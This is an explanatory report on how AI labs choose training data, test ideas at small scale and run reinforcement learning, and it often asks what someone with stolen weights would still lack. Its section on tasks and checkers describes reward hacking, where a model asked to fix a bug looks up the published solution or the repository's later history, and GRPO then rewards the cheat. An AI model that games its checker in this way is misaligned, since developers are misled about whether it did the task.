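Classifiers made more difference. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring pages, and the best was a simple program that looks at words and pairs of words. It learns from examples of good and ordinary pages, so the team had to decide what a good page looks like. When they used Wikipedia as the example, the model trained on the selected pages had an average score of 35.7. A mix of sources like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 raised the average to 37.5. The best examples were instructions with answers, combined with popular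 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and these raised it to 41.0. Keeping the top 10% of pages instead of the top 20% added 2.3 points. Overall, the details of the classifier moved the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 35% to 44%.

Human ratings of quality were of limited use for picking good pages. Hugging Face instead had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings. Applying the classifier to all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 chip-hours and left 1.3 trillion. A model trained on these scored 57% on a test of science questions, compared with 46% without the filter. The filter also shifted the subject matter towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel, which might not be a worthwhile trade-off for a general-purpose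 assistant.

### Mixing the sources

Ai2 then had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It divided its web pages into 24 topics and worked out the proportions by experiment:

1. Train about five tiny models per topic, each with 30 million weights and a different random mix.
2. For each test, fit a formula that predicts the score from the mix.
3. Search for the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any topic more than about four to seven times.

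The resulting mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a check with models of 1 billion weights, scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tests. Meanwhile, Ai2 was improving its sources, and the academic papers arrived late, so it froze the mix it had, treated it as a single source and repeated the procedure with the new material. The final mix was 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% code, with mathematical pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest.

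The procedure optimises for whatever the tests measure, so Ai2 got a different mix when it switched to tests that emphasised coding. Results also depend on earlier steps. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources improved three weaker web datasets but lowered the score of their own best dataset by 1.2 points.

Nvidia changes the mix of training data partway through training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety, then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Web text fell from about 49% of the mix to 38%.

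Nvidia has published much of its training data, which other developers use. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists one of Nvidia's web collections as 13.7% of the model's training mix. The model's developers still had to choose proportions, and they used Nvidia's best question-and-answer text twice and left out its medium-quality pages.

### Adding synthetic data

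Synthetic data is text generated by a model for use in training. Ai2 used most of its synthetic data in a late stage of training that covered 100 billion tokens. To test a source, the team continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 such trials and kept five, four of them newly synthesised. One source started from the 7,500 practice problems that come with MATH, a mathematics test, and added 100 similar problems for each. Training on it raised the MATH score by 13 points.

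Small formatting details in the data can have a large effect. When the trial data contained the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0. The model had not seen the markers in pre-training and kept printing them in its answers, which disrupted the automatic scoring. Replacing the markers with ordinary text avoided most of the drop.

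Ai2 also tried a mix with more mathematics, code and reasoning. The model trained on it scored 60.8 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, but 69.6 on general multiple-choice questions, compared with 77.4. Experiments can measure this trade-off, but the team has to decide which ability it wants more.

Synthetic data doesn't always help. Ai2 tested five kinds of rewritten web text from Nvidia, and four did worse than ordinary pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that synthetic text alone scored 60.6 on Li and colleagues' average, only slightly below the 61.3 for a selection of real pages and synthetic questions.

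Some of the larger gains also need careful interpretation. Nvidia generated questions modelled on the practice sets of many public tests. In a trial, these raised the score on GPQA, a test of advanced science, from 30.8 to 41.9, but the gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was under two points. Part of the GPQA gain may have come from the model learning the style of that test's questions.

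### Keeping test material out

If test questions get into the training data, which is called contamination, test scores can mislead the team about every other choice. Ai2 wrote a program that checks whether short word sequences from each training document appear in its tests, and examines the surrounding text when they do. The first version missed one reading test because of a processing error. Ai2 ran the program only on data for the later stages of training, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most near the end.

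Some public datasets contain complete benchmark test sets. To measure the effect, Ai2 trained matching models with and without the contaminated text. Some scores fell substantially after the cleaning, but others did not change. The model trained on clean data did better on GSM8K, even though that test set had leaked completely. Li and colleagues likewise saw no loss on MMLU after removing matching questions. A team therefore has to run the comparison to know whether contamination has inflated a score, and by how much.

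### What developers keep to themselves

Open-weight releases rarely come with their training data, and outsiders seldom see licensed text, user conversations, or the data mixes a team rejected. Even Ettinger and colleagues report only three of the five candidate mixes they built for the late stage.

The text and ratings that companies buy from experts are also private, but the spending is partly visible through Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and judge material for AI developers. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting, put Mercor's payments to more than 30,000 contractors at over $1.5 million a day. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) relays press reports of a financial document that puts Mercor's revenue for the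 first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor passes on roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $2.3 million a day. These figures don't measure total spending on training data, because part of the money pays for testing models and Mercor has several competitors.

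A newcomer with enough money can hire many of the same people. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that frontier developers and ordinary companies draw on the same experts and methods, and that what Mercor learns from one group improves its work for the other. He was announcing $750 million of new investment, so he had reason to make this sound attractive. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese model developers. But a customer still has to know which tasks to order, and the data that earlier customers bought may not be for sale.

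### Why the weights don't give the data back

The weights are too small to hold the training text, and training blends the text so thoroughly that it can't be separated again. At each step, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 combined the gradients from 8 million tokens into a single adjustment, and training took nearly 700,000 steps. The passages a model can recite give at best a rough idea of the proportions of the training mix. They give no information about the 79 of every 80 pages that the team dropped, or why it dropped them.

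A model's output can still be training data for someone else. Ai2 and Nvidia used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models to write or rewrite text, and Ai2 also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Anyone with a frontier model's weights can generate text this way as fast as their chips allow, and can also use the model to rate web pages, as Hugging Face did with Llama 3. They would still need the raw pages, the tests and the trial runs.

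Publishing a model can bring legal conditions that come from its training data. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who distributes a model trained on one of Nvidia's synthetic datasets must follow the licences of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models wrote the text. Ai2 recreated two mathematics datasets with Qwen3 because the originals came from Llama and carried extra restrictions. Such terms would be unlikely to deter someone who had stolen the weights.

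## How do labs decide what to change in the next model?

Besides the data mix, a team can change the next model's structure, optimiser, schedule or number format, and its researchers usually have more ideas than they can use. They can't try each idea at full size, so, as with data, they train small models and try to work out which improvements would also work in a large one.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

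The Llama Team's scaling law gave the best number of training tokens for a compute budget. Another kind predicts the loss itself:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + a\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where *C* is the compute, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *a* and γ are numbers that researchers fit to small runs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, trace the power law to a paper by Kaplan and colleagues, and the floor to the paper on a model called Chinchilla. The part of the loss above the floor is the excess loss. If γ is 0.10, ten times the compute lowers it by about a fifth.

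Labs use such formulas to judge whether a new idea will still help in a much larger model, and Wang and colleagues tested how accurate the predictions are at larger scales. They trained models of two designs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Ai2's Olmo 3, on five compute budgets between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations. They then predicted the loss of four larger runs, the biggest using nearly ten times the top budget, and all four predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss.

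A 0.5% error in predicted loss is equivalent to a difference of about 13% in compute, because in the two larger Olmo-style runs, 3.3 times the compute lowered the loss by only 4.8%. With such a prediction, a team could notice that a large run was going badly wrong, but could not tell whether a change equivalent to 5% more compute was working. To judge a change that small, the team has to train models with and without it.

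The formula matters too. A common version adds the loss from too small a model to the loss from too little data. Wang and colleagues prefer one in which improvements in the two reinforce each other. In an earlier study they cite, which predicted runs larger than those it had fitted, the additive version was off by 5.2% on average and the newer one by 0.7%, though the two did about equally well on another set of runs.

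### Comparing ideas on a ladder

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one lab's procedure in some detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Every proposed change to the recipe, the data or the number format had to go through a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size. The rungs went from about 0.3 billion to 6 billion active weights, with the same proportions of width to depth and the same number of training tokens per weight. For each change, the team did the following:

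1. Train the current recipe at every rung and fit a scaling law to the results.
2. Train the models again with the change.
3. Use the fitted curve to work out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss.
4. Divide that by the compute the changed model used. The result is the change's compute efficiency, and anything above 1 is an improvement.
5. Accept the change if it is reliably more efficient across the rungs and does not harm stability or scores on other tests.

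Reflection AI found that differences under 5% could be noise and that models with fewer than 0.5 billion active weights gave little useful signal.

The upper rungs take a lot of compute. The number of tokens rises with the number of weights, so compute rises with the square of the model's size. With as many tokens per weight as the final run, the 6-billion rung would take about a fifteenth of the compute, so testing fifteen changes separately at that size would take as much as Beam's pre-training. The team therefore periodically trained the next-largest rung with many proposed changes at once. If the result matched the prediction, that version became the new baseline. Testing changes together also exposed those that interfered with each other.

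An invented example shows how a ladder can mislead. Let *x* be the compute relative to the smallest run, and suppose the excess losses of two methods are

$$A(x) = 1.00\,x^{-0.10}, \qquad B(x) = 1.05\,x^{-0.12}$$

Method B starts 5% worse but improves faster. The curves cross where *x*<sup>0.02</sup> = 1.05, at *x* = 1.05<sup>50</sup>, or about 11.

| Compute (*x*) | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B | Compute efficiency of B relative to A |
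|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.348 | 3.87 |

A team that stops its ladder at 10 and picks the design with the lower loss would choose A. If its final run is at 10,000, it would need almost four times the compute to match B's loss. The last column shows B's efficiency climbing at every rung, so a careful team would run another rung before deciding. Extrapolating from the first three rungs is risky, however. If B's exponent were 0.11 instead of 0.12, the curves would cross at about 130 instead of 11, and a few noisy runs might not distinguish the two. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) addresses this by fitting an exponent to each design's ladder and reporting its margin of error.

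Such reversals do happen. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how often to repeat a limited set of training text. With text derived from Wikipedia, a model of 35 million weights did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million weights 24 was clearly better. These models are tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence of where the ranking would reverse for large ones. But *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, makes the same point about the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

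Reflection AI's ladder also had to account for repeated data. Beam's final run went through its code data 2.3 times on average. A small model trained on far fewer tokens would train on each piece of code at most once, so the ladder would favour choices that work only with fresh data. The team therefore shrank the available data at each rung in proportion to the training tokens, which kept the number of passes about the same as in the final run.

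Chance can also hide a real difference. *DataDecide* (2025) describes 1,050 models trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, with three random starting points for each combination. At the largest size, 1 billion weights, accuracy varied between runs that differed only in their random start, with a standard deviation of as much as 2 percentage points for some recipes. To detect a gain of about 1%, like the one from Hugging Face's filtering rules, a lab has to repeat its runs or use a more sensitive measure, such as the loss.

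### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A comparison is fair only if each model has suitable settings, so Wang and colleagues offer three versions of their test. The cheapest trains one model at each of the five budgets and reuses the old design's learning rate and batch size. The fullest tries four to six model sizes at each budget, each with, say, sixteen combinations of learning rate and batch size. At the chip speed Meta achieved with Llama and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the cheapest version costs about $200 and the fullest about $16,000. The cheapest version may lead researchers to reject a good idea that only needed a different learning rate.

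Nobody can afford such a search on a full-size model, so researchers have looked for rules that carry settings upwards. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, proposed the best-known one. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before. Adam, the standard optimiser, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the moves tend to push the sum in the same direction. In a wider layer, the sum therefore changes more. To cancel this, the learning rate for the tables inside the model should fall in proportion to the width *n*:

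$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

When a model is made wider, the first table, which turns tokens into numbers, keeps the same learning rate. The last table needs a lower rate and smaller starting values. Using one rate for the whole model works less well, because a rate low enough to keep the wide layers stable would barely train the first table.

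Yang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million weights and a width of 256, so they had to cut the learning rate for the inner weight matrices to a sixteenth for the large model. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model, which performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model of twice its size. Some of the gain may have other causes, because the team switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers after the run kept diverging, and the model they trained for comparison mistakenly used a different type of attention. In their translation and text-understanding experiments, copying the settings without the rule made the large models diverge.

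The theory covers width. For depth, batch size and length of training, Yang and colleagues relied on small experiments, in which the best settings mostly stayed the same. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to more dimensions but shows that the best settings change with the number of training tokens. This matters because the final run is nearly always longer than the tests.

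Researchers disagree about how to correct for this. Reflection AI adopted a formula from an earlier paper in which each doubling of the training tokens lowers the best learning rate by about 20%. Wang and colleagues measured a drop of about 10% for both their designs, and cite another study in which the best rate rises by about 24%. The studies used different optimisers and schedules, so each may be right for its own set-up. A newcomer who looked up the rule could easily choose the wrong one, and would have to run a learning-rate search to find out.

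Even a law fitted to a team's own runs gives only a starting point. Wang and colleagues' predictions of the best learning rate were off by 35% on average for one design and 23% for the other. When they trained a model of 1 billion weights on 150 billion tokens, much longer than any run on their ladder at that size, the rate they chose was 3.6 times the prediction. They also couldn't save time by stopping runs that looked weak early on, because runs with low learning rates were ahead for most of training. The run with the chosen rate overtook them only in the final phase, when the learning rate falls.

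The whole search, including a later stage with longer passages of text, cost about eleven times as much as a single run with the chosen settings. In pre-training, every setting tried came within 1% of the best, so a team willing to accept a slightly worse model could have skipped most of the search.

### Looking for instabilities in small models

Some settings that work in small models make large ones unstable. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) showed a way to study this with little compute. Raising the learning rate in small models produced the same failures that other teams had reported at large scale. One was the growth of attention scores, which later caused problems for Marin. Another was a drift in the output scores, which appeared in a model of only 2.4 million weights. The usual remedies,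 QK-Norm and a penalty on the output scores, also worked in the small models.

They then recorded the largest attention score 2,000 steps into training, in models of increasing size without QK-Norm, and found that every run with a score above 10,000 diverged. From the trend at a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the next size up, a model with 4.8 billion weights, would exceed 10,000 and diverge. They trained the model and it diverged, with a score close to the predicted one.

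The same approach revealed a less familiar problem. Gradients shrink as models grow, and eventually become about as small as the constant (10<sup>-8</sup> by default) that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The updates then become too small, and parts of the model stop learning properly. Lowering the constant to 10<sup>-15</sup> improved a model of 4.8 billion weights. Reflection AI used 10<sup>-16</sup> for Beam.

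Marin might have learned from a few small runs at high learning rates that its design was fragile without QK-Norm. That isn't certain, because Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and Marin's loss jumped in sudden spikes. Small runs also don't guarantee that a large run will be free of surprises, because researchers can look for a problem in small models only if they know what to measure. Beam had QK-Norm from the start, but its attention layers still produced extreme values, which Reflection AI suppressed by adding another small component to the model. The team also found that the assignment of tokens to experts can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training.

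### Tests that outsiders haven't seen

All these decisions depend on what a lab measures. Held-out loss is sensitive to small changes but isn't enough on its own. In Wang and colleagues' search, the settings with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark scores, so the researchers had to weigh the two.

Public benchmarks become less useful as models improve. If models already score 97% on a test of 500 questions, only 15 questions are left to tell a better model from a worse one, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. Ai2 found that public questions also leak into training data. Anything that helps a model memorise, such as repeating the data more often, then raises its score on the leaked test, so a team choosing between recipes would see progress that disappears on new questions.

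Labs therefore build private tests. Reflection AI tested its ladder on its own collections of code and web pages, and removed matching text from all its training data.

Even a private test can mislead a lab. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested its GPT-4.5 experiments on its internal code, which should have been safe because nobody outside had seen it. The models seemed to be getting much better at handling unfamiliar code, but partway through a run the team realised that the models had memorised public code that had been copied into the internal code. The article, from the outside research firm SemiAnalysis, gives no source for this account, though it is plausible because programmers often copy public code. The article also lists untested design choices and a lack of proper tests for long passages among the causes of Llama 4's failure.

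Someone with a frontier model's weights doesn't get the lab's private tests, but could build substitutes from unpublished code, which any software company has, and from questions written by paid experts. Running the model on these tests would show what a good score looks like. The holder would still lack the scores of the lab's earlier and smaller models, which show how much a typical improvement raises scores and which tests on small models predicted success at full size.

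### Where the research compute goes

All this testing uses a lot of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI how much of the total goes to the runs that produce released models. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come partly from documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026:

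| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar it spent on final training runs. The ratio was about seven to one at Z.ai and a little over three to one at MiniMax.

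These are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the company's share falls to 12.2%. They also give two different ranges for chip efficiency during reinforcement learning, and lower efficiency makes final runs more expensive. The table measures money rather than computation, and an experiment usually gets less computation out of each chip-hour than a final run does. For Anthropic's model training, Epoch AI has only a press figure of $4.1 billion, with no split between final runs and experiments.

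The work outside the final runs includes basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released, as well as tests of ideas for the next model. An outsider who already knew the results of those tests could therefore avoid a smaller share of the work than the table suggests, and nobody has published an estimate of that share.

Denain and Wu point out that a company following the leaders should be able to skip many experiments by copying what already works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Epoch AI concludes that companies still need experiments even as ideas spread from the leaders, because both companies spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and some of what the two Chinese firms were testing may have been new.

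### The record of failed experiments

A finished model's weights contain the ideas the lab kept. Anyone with Beam's weights could find and copy the extra component in its attention layers, but they would learn only from the report that Reflection AI had also tried a simpler version and another technique, and that neither worked as well. Most labs disclose less. Wang and colleagues complain that public reports rarely explain which ideas a team abandoned and why, and their project asks contributors to publish failed trials and search choices as well as successes.

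Someone who has only a frontier model's weights also lacks the smaller models that the lab trained with the same recipe. To test whether a new idea improves on that recipe, the lab trains small models with the idea and compares them with the ones it already has. Without those earlier models, an outsider would have to write their own recipe and train small models with it, and an idea that improves their recipe might not improve the lab's.

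A thief who reached the lab's experiment database would get the missing baselines and the results of most failed experiments. But a researcher may have rejected an idea because its learning rate was wrong, or because the ladder stopped just short of the model size at which it starts to help. The person who ran the experiment may remember that and think the idea is worth another try, while a stranger reading the database would see only that it failed.

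## What does reinforcement learning require beyond the model itself?

Pre-training has a single task, predicting the next token, and the training text supplies the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer has to supply the tasks, somewhere to attempt them and a way to score the results. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI, RL has become central to how leading companies train their models. The change began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check.

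Training runs in a loop:

1. Copies of the model attempt each task several times. They run on serving software, the kind of program that answers users' requests, because it generates text much faster than training software does.
2. A checker scores every attempt. It may compare the answer with a known one, run tests on a piece of code, or have another model judge the work against a list of criteria.
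3. A trainer, which uses different software and often different chips, adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the copies, and the loop starts again.

### Turning scores into changes to the weights

The trainer needs a rule for the third step. A popular one is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1, a reasoning model that other teams soon reproduced. Suppose the copies make *G* attempts at one question, and attempt *i* gets a score *r<sub>i</sub>*. The rule first compares each score with the rest of the group:

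$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two attempts out of eight are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage *A* of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The trainer adjusts the weights to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

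where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in attempt *i*, and *t* counts through them.

- ρ is the probability that the model in training gives a token, divided by the probability it had in the version that wrote the attempt. Multiplying ρ by *A* makes tokens from good attempts likelier and tokens from bad attempts less likely.
- The clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the minimum takes the lower of the two products. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good attempt started at 10%, the trainer gains nothing by raising it above 12%. This stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much at once.
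- *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL. It is zero when the two agree on a token, and β sets how heavily it counts.
- Dividing by *n<sub>i</sub>* gives a long attempt the same total weight as a short one.

DeepSeek's team used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO to train a model of 7 billion weights. The model made 64 attempts at each question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and its score on the MATH test rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the average score of all the attempts at that question, which saves a lot of memory.

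Researchers still modify the rule. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both leave out *D*. *Reasoning Curriculum* also skips questions where all attempts were right or all were wrong, since equal scores give the trainer nothing to compare.

The formula takes only a few lines of code. Most of the engineering goes into running the loop on many chips.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

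Suppose the median attempt takes 5 minutes and the longest takes 60. A synchronous trainer, which waits for the whole batch, can't start for 60 minutes. A chip that finished a typical attempt sits idle for the other 55.

Real batches are often this uneven. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by Garg describes a test in which a model answered 40 arithmetic problems 32 times each. About 99% of the answers were ready in 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80 seconds. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1% of attempts on Meituan's systems are more than ten times the median length. Adding chips doesn't help much, because a model writes each attempt one token at a time. Hu and colleagues also warn against discarding the longest attempts, because they often contain the reasoning most worth learning from.

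Generation takes a long time even without stragglers. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open RL libraries, calculates that generating 512 attempts of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-weight model would take 3.7 hours on one H100, or about 28 minutes on eight.

Nearly all the libraries handle this the same way. One group of chips generates attempts continuously, another trains on whatever has finished, and a buffer connects them. The problem with this asynchronous method is that the trainer learns from attempts by older versions of the model. Under the usual rule, the clip then keeps the new model close to an outdated one.

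Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, measured the damage with a model of 1.5 billion weights. They limited how many versions old an attempt could be and compared the usual rule with a corrected one. The correction measures the clip from a recent version of the model, and gives more weight to tokens that the recent version is likelier to write than the old one was. These are the scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

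| Oldest version allowed | Usual rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 42.0 | n/a |
| 1 behind | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 behind | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 behind | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Each figure comes from a single run. With the usual rule, a lag of four versions did more harm than a lag of eight, probably because uncorrected training is erratic. The corrected rule worked well up to about eight versions. Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025) also reports that asynchronous runs on models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights were sometimes unstable until the team corrected for old attempts.

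DORA, Hu and colleagues' system, keeps several versions of the model running so that each attempt finishes on the version that started it. As old attempts finish, DORA moves chips to the newest version. On 64 GPUs, this cut the time the trainer spent waiting for attempts from 14.9 minutes per step to 1.8. *Recipe*, part of the documentation for ByteDance's open RL library verl, gives results for a similar asynchronous trainer.

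| System | Weights | Chips | Speed compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 1.5 billion | 128 | 2.8 times |
| AReaL | 32 billion | 384 | 1.6 times |
| verl | 7 billion | 128 | 2.4 to 2.7 times |
| DORA | 32 billion | 128 | 2.1 times |
| DORA in production | about 500 billion | up to 4,096 | 2 to 4 times |

The AReaL gains are relative to the team's own synchronous version. They shrink to 2.3 and 1.5 times against verl's synchronous trainer, which was faster. Hu and colleagues ran every method in their company's private framework and did not test DORA against AReaL or verl.

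The open libraries handle old attempts in three ways. They discard attempts that are too old, cap the number of batches in progress, or keep old attempts but change how much they count. Prime Intellect's prime-rl does all three, while slime, from the Chinese group THUDM, relies on reweighting. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a blog survey, lists eight recent open-weight models whose developers report gains of two to three times, each with its own way of keeping training stable.

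There is a choice of methods but no agreed limit. Hu and colleagues chose their limit by hand and found that a limit of three versions slowed learning compared with a limit of one. *ReFlow* (October 2026) still calls this a dilemma, because a tight limit leaves chips idle and a loose one destabilises training. The number of chips each stage needs also shifts during a run and differs between models, tasks and hardware.

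### When serving and training software disagree

Another problem is that the serving software that writes an attempt and the training software that learns from it give the same token slightly different probabilities, even if both use the newest weights. This happens because they do the same arithmetic in different ways. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the difference token by token for one set of weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

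Much of the difference comes from rounding. Most training uses a two-byte format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003. If it starts with 1 and 0.003, the result rounds to 1, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. The order of addition can depend on the batch size and on how the software divides the model among chips. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) notes that two programs may also round at different points in the same calculation.

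A difference in one token's probability is usually tiny, but an attempt can have tens of thousands of tokens. If one program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other did, their probabilities for a whole 10,000-token attempt would differ by a factor of about 22,000. This is an extreme case, because real errors partly cancel. But the trainer relies on the probability that the model would write each token, and when that probability is wrong, it adjusts the weights in slightly wrong directions. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that attempts which seem to come from the current model in effect come from a different one. The software doesn't crash, but the run may learn poorly or collapse.

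Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, proposed going back to FP16, the older two-byte format, which represents numbers eight times as finely as BF16. In the example above, both orders of addition give the same answer in FP16. FP16's narrow range causes trouble in pre-training, but by the time RL starts, the size of the model's numbers has settled. In tests with several update rules, several model families and two open libraries, training with FP16 was more stable and reached better results. The change takes a few lines of code. Qi and colleagues estimate that an earlier remedy, calculating a correction for each attempt, takes about 25% of the training cost. A third approach, matching the two programs by hand, requires deep knowledge of both.

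FP16 did not settle how to fix the mismatch. *FP8-RL* (2026), which uses one-byte numbers to speed up generation, lists it as one of several remedies, and two of the papers above on the mismatch appeared about a year after Qi and colleagues' result. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error from old weights, which grows with each update, from the error in the arithmetic, which stays about the same, so correcting for one does not remove the other. The paper also lists a cause unrelated to arithmetic. If the serving software passes plain text to the trainer, the trainer may split it into different tokens from the ones the model wrote. Passing the token numbers instead fixes this.

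In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can change which experts process a token, so the trainer may adjust experts that took no part in the attempt. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this in DeepSeek-V3.2 by recording the serving software's choice of experts and making the trainer use it. They also recorded which unlikely tokens the serving software had ruled out. In March 2026 Hugging Face wrote that no open asynchronous library did either. A reader asked whether Megatron, Nvidia's training software, already supported the first. *FP8-RL* describes a published method for replaying the choice of experts, which outsiders can follow.

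### Tasks, environments and checkers

To train a model on a mathematics problem, a developer needs only the question and the answer. Training an agent, a model that takes actions such as running programs or clicking through a website, also requires an environment for it to act in. This might be a copy of a code repository with a bug in it, or an imitation of a booking site or spreadsheet program. Each attempt changes files and settings, so each needs its own isolated copy. A batch of 128 tasks with 16 attempts at each, an example from Fu and colleagues, needs 2,048 copies. Some copies will be slow or fail, and *Part II* (2025), on Alibaba's open system ROLL Flash, describes running spare ones to keep the batch moving. According to Hugging Face, MiniMax used more than 100,000 different environments and agent set-ups for its M2.5 model, with millions of attempts a day.

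A task also has to be the right difficulty. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success, compared with 73% for a group of 64. When no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so some builders check by having a person solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would drop a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore need replacing as the model improves, and a set that suited one model may be too easy for its successor.

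Interviewees worried most about attempts that get a high score without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might search for the published solution or find the fix in the repository's later history. Training then reinforces the cheating. If one attempt in eight exploits the checker and the other seven fail without cheating, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of 2.65, more than either honest success received in the earlier example.

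Builders therefore have to try strong models on a new task, look for attempts that scored well without solving it, change the task or the checker, and try again. One founder told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". A checker can also be sound but too crude to judge quality, as when software tests pass code that a good engineer would reject.

Companies can buy much of this work. SemiAnalysis explains that labs outsource jobs such as copying websites because they are routine and slow. The suppliers include the data company Mercor and many start-ups. Barber and Denain collected these prices:

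| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often $300,000 to over $1 million, some per quarter |
| Sole use of a set of tasks | four to five times the shared price |

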